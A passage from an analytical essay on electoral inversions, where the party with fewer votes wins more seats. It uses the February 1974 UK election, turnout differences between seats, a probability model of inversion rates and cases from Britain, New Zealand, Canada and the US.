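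Boehmer and colleagues infer from the contrast between the two elections that a significant share of voters can change their minds within months. That may well be true, but these results are weak evidence for it. The swing from the Conservatives to Labour was only about two points, and a small swing can move many seats. Labour received 184,000 fewer votes than in February and the Conservatives lost 1.4 million, while the total vote fell by 2.1 million and turnout dropped from 78.8% to 72.8%. In principle, nearly all of the change could have come from people who stayed at home. Millions of voters could also have switched in opposite directions, largely offsetting each other in the totals.

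The district results are more useful as a test of the noise model. Between the two sets of winners, 28 seats changed hands, fairly close to the roughly 35 expected from random swaps at February's threshold of 0.07. But random swaps would have moved seats in both directions between the two main parties, whereas 17 seats went from the Conservatives to Labour and none went the other way. The model predicted about the right number of changes, but it treated districts as independent when they plainly moved together.

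### How Labour won with fewer votes

An inversion requires the party with fewer votes to use them more efficiently, and there are several ways for this to happen.

Uneven margins are the most familiar one, as in the seven-district example, where B piled up votes in D5 and D6. In February 1974 Labour had the largest majorities. It won Hemsworth by 34,941 votes, Rother Valley by 33,474 and Rhondda by 30,141, while the largest Conservative majority was 25,379. These majorities in mining areas should have hurt Labour, so something else must have more than offset them.

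A likely answer is that fewer people voted in the seats Labour won. Averaging Election Polling's figures gives about 46,000 votes per seat in those Labour won and 53,000 in those the Conservatives won. Labour's seats included shrinking inner-city districts such as Newcastle upon Tyne Central, where only 16,362 people voted. Fylde South, a Conservative seat, also elected one MP, but 70,151 people voted there.

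The effect is large enough to account for the inversion. Each party led the other by roughly 20 points on average in the seats it won. At that margin, if the same number of votes had been cast in every Labour and Conservative seat, and the parties' shares in each seat had not changed, Labour would have gained about 400,000 votes on the Conservatives, twice the Conservative lead. Each party would have won the same seats, but Labour would also have come first in votes.

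Third parties can produce an inversion by beating one main party more often than the other. The Conservatives lost Bodmin to a third party despite winning 20,274 votes, while Labour wasted only 5,328 there. Plaid Cymru nearly beat Labour in Carmarthen. A third party can also win votes without seats, which lets the main parties win districts with smaller shares and makes the national vote a poorer guide to which party won each district.

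### How often to expect an inversion

The geometry used to calculate the effect of random ballot errors also gives the probability of an inversion. Suppose parties A and B contest many districts of equal size, and A's lead in each is an independent draw from the same bell curve centred on zero. A's national lead in votes is the sum of these leads, and its lead in seats is the sum of their signs, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. These totals have a correlation of √(2/π), or about 0.80. The probability that they have opposite signs, which is an inversion, is arccos(√(2/π))/π, or about 21%.

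If the district leads are instead spread evenly between two limits, the correlation is √3/2 and the probability of an inversion is exactly one in six. Inversions would therefore be common in a country where districts voted independently of each other and neither party had an advantage.

Real inversions are rarer because voters across a country tend to move together, so one party is usually several points ahead. To allow for this, fix the national lead in votes and let the rest vary. Take 635 equal districts, with leads that have a standard deviation of 26 points, as the cube rule implies. Each point of lead in votes is then worth about 19.5 seats of lead on average, with a standard deviation of about 15 seats:

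| National lead in votes | Average lead in seats | Chance of an inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 10 | 26% |
| 0.7 points | 14 | 18% |
| 1 point | 20 | 10% |
| 2 points | 39 | 0.5% |

Even with no built-in advantage for either party, a party with a vote lead like the Conservatives' in February 1974 would finish second in seats about one time in five. The Conservatives seem to have been moderately unlucky, though the unequal seats suggest that luck was not the only reason.

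The New York Sun's *Facts on British Election History* lists two British elections in which the party with the most votes did not win, February 1974 and 1951. In 1951, Labour had 48.8% of the vote and the Conservatives and their allies 48.0%, but the Conservatives won by 321 seats to 295. Part of Labour's lead in votes arose because four Ulster Unionists on the Conservative side had no opponents, so nobody in their districts voted.

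New Zealand had inversions in two consecutive elections. The National Party won slightly fewer votes than Labour in both, but took 51 seats to Labour's 40 in 1978 and 47 to 43 in 1981. Discontent with these results helped persuade the country to adopt proportional representation in the 1990s.

In Canada's 2019 election, the Conservatives led the Liberals by 1.2 points in the popular vote but won 36 fewer seats, 121 to 157. Luck is a poor explanation for this gap. In a model with 338 districts, the standard deviation is about 11 seats, so a deficit of 36 would be extraordinary even if the two parties had tied in votes. The Conservatives had won huge majorities in Alberta and Saskatchewan, where extra votes could not win them any more seats.

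### Inversions and narrow wins

The February 1974 election was both an inversion and extremely close, but these are separate properties. Whether an election is an inversion depends on the national vote totals, which are not used to calculate the ballot margin.

The Canadian election of 2019 was an inversion, but the Liberals could have lost 17 seats directly to the Conservatives and still come first. Shifting that many seats would normally take thousands of well-placed votes, as it did for the 13 seats in 2025.

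In the 2024 US House election, by contrast, the Republicans won the most votes and the most seats, but 3,657 ballots could have given the Democrats the House. Britain's 1964 election was also close, and the party with the most votes again won the most seats. Labour led the Conservatives by 43.75% to 41.87% and won 317 of the 630 seats, according to Election Polling's *Election 1964 Results*, so losing two seats would have ended its majority.

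Two small hypothetical elections show that an inversion and sensitivity to switched votes can occur independently. Each has seven districts of 100 voters, and A beats B by four seats to three in both. In the first, A wins its four districts by 70 to 30 and gets no votes in the others. B has 420 votes to A's 280, a large inversion, but taking even one district from A would require switching 21 ballots. In the second, the winner of every district gets 51 votes. A leads by 351 votes to 349, so there is no inversion, but switching two ballots in a district A won would put B ahead in seats.

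Even in February 1974, ending the inversion did not require changing the largest party. Switching 162 ballots in three districts would have done both by putting the Conservatives first in seats. Labour could also have ended the inversion and remained the largest party by overtaking the Conservatives in votes, but that would have taken about 100,000 switched ballots.
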